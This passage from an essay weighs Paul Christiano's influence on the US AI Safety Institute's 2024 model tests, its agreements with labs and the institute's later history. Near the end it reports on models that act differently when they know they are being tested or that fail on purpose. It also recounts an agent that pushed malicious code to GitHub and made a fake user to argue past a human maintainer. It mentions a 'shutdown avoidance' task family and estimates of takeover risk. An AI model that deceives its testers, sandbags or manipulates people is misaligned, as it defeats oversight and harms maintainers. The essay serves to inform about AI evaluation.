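Critics could point to Christiano's public statements about AI. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" and cited a podcast interview from the year before, in which he estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead. He also gave a "50/50 chance of doom", in a broader sense, shortly after AI reached human level. Critics of effective altruism argued that this focus on extinction drew attention away from harms people could already measure, such as bias and misinformation.

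The report of a revolt was based on at least two anonymous sources and gave no number for the people who had threatened to leave. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, one reader pointed out that the story might reflect only two disgruntled people, while another still thought it more likely than not to be broadly correct.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order had given NIST. He also thought the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring. But he sympathized with scientists used to carefully grounded measurement, since nobody had an established way to test for hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped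 Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it would lead NIST's best scientists to leave.

Raimondo went ahead, saying that the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer". Nothing in the two published tests supports the fear about objectivity, since the institutes reported their margins of error and declined to say whether the models were safe. Critics who wanted more attention to bias and misinformation could still object to the choice of topics, but that choice followed largely from the executive order.

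### Who got the credit

Later commentary mostly credited the institute or its director, Elizabeth Kelly. Kelly had spoken for the institute when it announced the agreements, and Insurance Journal listed the agreements among the work she had overseen. The AI Agent Index entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* names the two institutes and METR as the model's outside testers. The technical reports also credit the testing to the institutes. No outside observer seems to have assessed Christiano's part in the agreements or the tests.

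The closest thing to an assessment comes from Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who joined the institute on the same day as Christiano and stayed until January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) described developing and running tests as one of the institute's three main tasks and said that this "fell within [Christiano's] main ambit". He added that the work included the detailed agreements with the companies.

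That could mean Christiano helped write the agreements, or only that they belonged to the same branch of the institute's work. Reich also called Christiano the chief technology officer, a post that had gone to Elham Tabassi in February 2024, so these remarks are not a careful record of who did what. Still, Reich worked there throughout the period. It would also have been odd to negotiate access for testers without consulting the person in charge of designing the tests.

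Reich also said in the talk that the unpublished memoranda governed how the institute would get access to a model and when the parties would share information about the tests. These are some of the points missing from NIST's announcement, though Reich did not give the terms.

Some descriptions of Christiano's job exaggerate it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing him in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026), called him the former head of the institute, a position Kelly had held. The written introduction to the same interview gives his title correctly.

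### Signs of influence in the tests

The two tests match the duties that NIST had listed for Christiano, which suggests that he did his job. NIST would have expected the same of anyone in the post, however, so the match does not show what he did that another candidate would not have done.

The decision to test models' skills in AI development is more suggestive of Christiano's influence. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, recalled that she and a few others arrived after Kelly and then Christiano, and "started to build up our mandate". The institute's early focus was on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and the ways AI models might help develop other models harmfully.

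The last of these is close to Christiano's main worry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained how automated AI research could speed itself up. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, any improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, who can then find further improvements. The process might still slow down, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power. If it did not, he thought six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade or so. Developers might then build systems far more capable than people before they knew how to control them. The institute tested an early form of the ability to do AI research with MLAgentBench, in which models try to improve small machine-learning systems.

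Even so, Christiano may not have put the subject on the agenda. Reich listed autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, among the intended subjects of testing under the 2023 White House commitments. Concern about losing control of AI was therefore part of the government's plans before Christiano joined the US institute. The institutes also tested models' programming ability partly because it can be used in cyberattacks, a concern unrelated to loss of control.

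A change in the testers' access might also reflect Christiano's experience. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* criticized the British test of the June 2024 version because UK AISI had apparently received only very limited access. In the autumn, Anthropic gave US AISI the "helpful-only" model that served as a grader. Someone with long experience of outside testing would want such a model, but nothing public shows who asked for it.

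### The tasks from METR

The most visible link between Christiano and the tests is METR, the nonprofit that grew out of the testing project he had launched. US AISI and UK AISI disclosed that just over half of the UK institute's families of software and reasoning tasks were adapted from METR's. In the o1 test, the model succeeded in 11% of its attempts at a family of tasks called "Avoid Shutdown".

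UK AISI included the family in a set of capability tests, in which it assigned tasks to o1 and counted how often the model completed them. The 11% therefore measures skill. Despite the family's name, it is not evidence about whether o1 would resist a shutdown if nobody had given it that task.

The METR tasks show that Christiano's earlier work had spread, but they are poor evidence of what he did in government. UK AISI used them in its half of the joint tests, and could have done so whoever held Christiano's post in Washington. His own institute's half relied heavily on public benchmarks by outside researchers. METR was also testing these companies' models separately. It had briefly examined the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it later assessed both the upgraded version and an early o1. METR's staff also deserve credit for the tasks, because they kept the project going after Christiano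 had moved on.

### What would have happened without him

The US government would probably have reached some agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic without Christiano. Both companies had made voluntary commitments on safety testing, Anthropic had already let UK AISI test a model before release, and Kelly had been in charge for two months when Christiano arrived.

The companies also had reasons to accept government testing. Reich argued that it let them say they were not "grading our own homework", and that it might give them some protection from liability if their AI caused a disaster. Reich thought this was why the original White House commitments had not been hard to negotiate. But Reich had no direct knowledge of those talks, and a general pledge is easier to accept than detailed terms of access. The argument makes it likely that there would have been some agreement, but not necessarily by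 August 2024 or on the same terms.

Christiano may have made more difference to the speed and quality of the work. Congress had never authorized or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department had to build it with what Reich called "couch change" from its existing budget. Stanford lent Reich to the government at no cost. Reich recalled only 20 to 25 people at a staff retreat that summer. In an office that small, one person experienced in testing unreleased models could matter a lot, especially when the first test was due within weeks of the agreements. Without him, the institute might have started later or made more mistakes.

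Another capable evaluator could have run the same public benchmarks. UK AISI might well have tested both models even if US AISI had not been ready. The public would then have lost the American results but would probably still have had some government findings on each model.

The content of the tests is also evidence against Christiano having had a large personal influence. They mostly measured how much a model could help someone do harm, and did not measure whether it would deceive its developers or resist their control, the problem he had spent much of his career on. If he had been free to set the agenda, he would probably have included such tests.

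Christiano's official duties concentrated on national security, so he was not entirely free. Reich also described a wider strategy among people who worried about AI causing human extinction. They had found that demonstrations involving biological weapons got national security officials' attention when talk of extinction did not, and had begun to speak of "catastrophic" rather than "existential" risk. Reich could not name anyone who had directed this change. Christiano may have seen tests for misuse as a first step towards tests for loss of control, but there is no public evidence that he did.

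### The agreements and the institute after 2024

The testing arrangement continued after the people who set it up had left. Kelly left in February 2025, and the institute became CAISI that June. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) collects AI companies' answers about their safety practices. In connection with o3, a successor to o1, OpenAI listed the American and British institutes among the outside groups it had worked with.

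In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Much like the 2024 agreements, they provide for joint research and for testing before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The arrangement continued under a new administration and a new director, so it cannot have depended much on any one official. This also fits Reich's view that the companies had their own reasons to take part.

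The institute's leadership was less stable. In April 2026, its new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, reportedly left after four days. Chris Fall took over. Axios reported that Fall resigned in July, and the Commerce Department told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, filled in.

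The office still had no permanent director in November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the center more attention and money.

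The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By contrast, in 2024 the institutes published detailed scores and methods for both tests. Private testing can still warn a company or the government about a problem, but the public cannot check how good the tests are.

### Christiano's later views on testing

Christiano now has a formal role at OpenAI, one of the companies the 2024 agreements covered. He is a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk. In his September 2026 statement on joining, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable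 behavior and results", which is harder to do when the government keeps its test results private.

Christiano's estimate had risen by November. Speaking to Patel as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

That month he also described a problem that the 2024 tests were not designed to detect. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quoted him as saying in a Toronto lecture, "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested." He added that models were already adjusting their behaviour to what they thought an evaluator wanted. A model might therefore behave well in a test and differently after release, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. The steps the testers took in 2024 to avoid underestimating the models help when a model is trying to succeed, but may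 do little when it is not.

Christiano's example of bad conduct during a test came from UK AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. Field (2026) recounted in *'Sock puppets'* that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while trying to complete a task. When the software's human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake second user to argue that the code was reasonable. The agents in the 2024 tests worked on isolated virtual computers, where they had little opportunity to do anything similar. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment was still "probably not mature enough" to notice when things were starting to go wrong.
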